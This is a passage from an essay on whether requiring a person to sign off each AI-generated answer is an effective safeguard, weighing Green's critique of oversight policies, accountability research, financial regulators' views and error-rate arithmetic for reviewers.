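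The crumple zone comparison fits Purolea's owner less well than it fits an employee who has to work with what she is given. An owner who could hire a consultant but decides against it has made a choice the employee didn't have, and also keeps the profits.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, extends the objection from individuals to policies. He reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that they depend on oversight that people have not been shown to provide reliably. He argues that this makes matters worse, because the promise of oversight creates a false sense of security that can lead agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and can let both agencies and vendors avoid answering for the harm.

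Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the proposal. A private firm has no equivalent public review, but it could still produce that evidence by testing its reviewers with seeded errors before it counts their signatures as a safeguard. Green's pessimism about reviewers may be too general, since call screeners in Allegheny County followed wrong scores less often than right ones. But the screeners had other information about each family, and the evidence Green calls for would distinguish their situation from that of reviewers who have only the AI's answer.

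### Keeping someone responsible

Defenders of sign-off reply that people check more carefully if they will have to answer for the result. The experiments only partly support this. Accountability reduced students' errors but had no clear effect when researchers imposed it on pilots or on people screening job applicants. Accountability probably works best where the signer can do something about the error. A lawyer who has read about *Mata* knows what to look up, but the threat of a penalty will not help a payroll manager think of a law she does not know exists.

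The other part of the reply is that someone has to be responsible. A court cannot fine a chatbot, and an injured customer or an underpaid employee needs a person or firm to pursue. If a firm could escape liability by blaming its AI system, it would have less reason to choose a good one. This is a strong argument for holding the firm responsible, but a firm can be held responsible without having a junior employee sign every answer. The signature may even name the wrong person, as it did in *Arbuckle v Tanner*.

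Some financial regulators seem to be moving towards that distinction. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, had suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop.

British banks must already make named senior managers accountable for particular parts of the business, and regulators can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area. If a bank applied this to AI-generated regulatory advice, the senior manager would have to answer for the choice of system, the reviewers' workload and the results of any tests. She can change all of these, unlike the person who signs each answer.

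Removing the individual reviews would still let more errors through. At the firm with 1,000 answers and 40 errors a month, it would let through 12 more errors a month if reviewers catch 30 per cent, and 36 more if they catch 90 per cent. With the better AI and its inattentive reviewers, it would let through only one more error every two months. Ten-minute reviews of 1,000 answers take about 167 hours, and a senior manager might prevent more harm by spending that time on audits and on full reviews of the most serious questions. She could make that choice responsibly only if she had measured both error rates.

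In a very small firm, moving accountability upwards makes no difference, because the owner is the senior manager, the reviewer and the user who asked the question. She answers for the error whichever of these roles is legally responsible.
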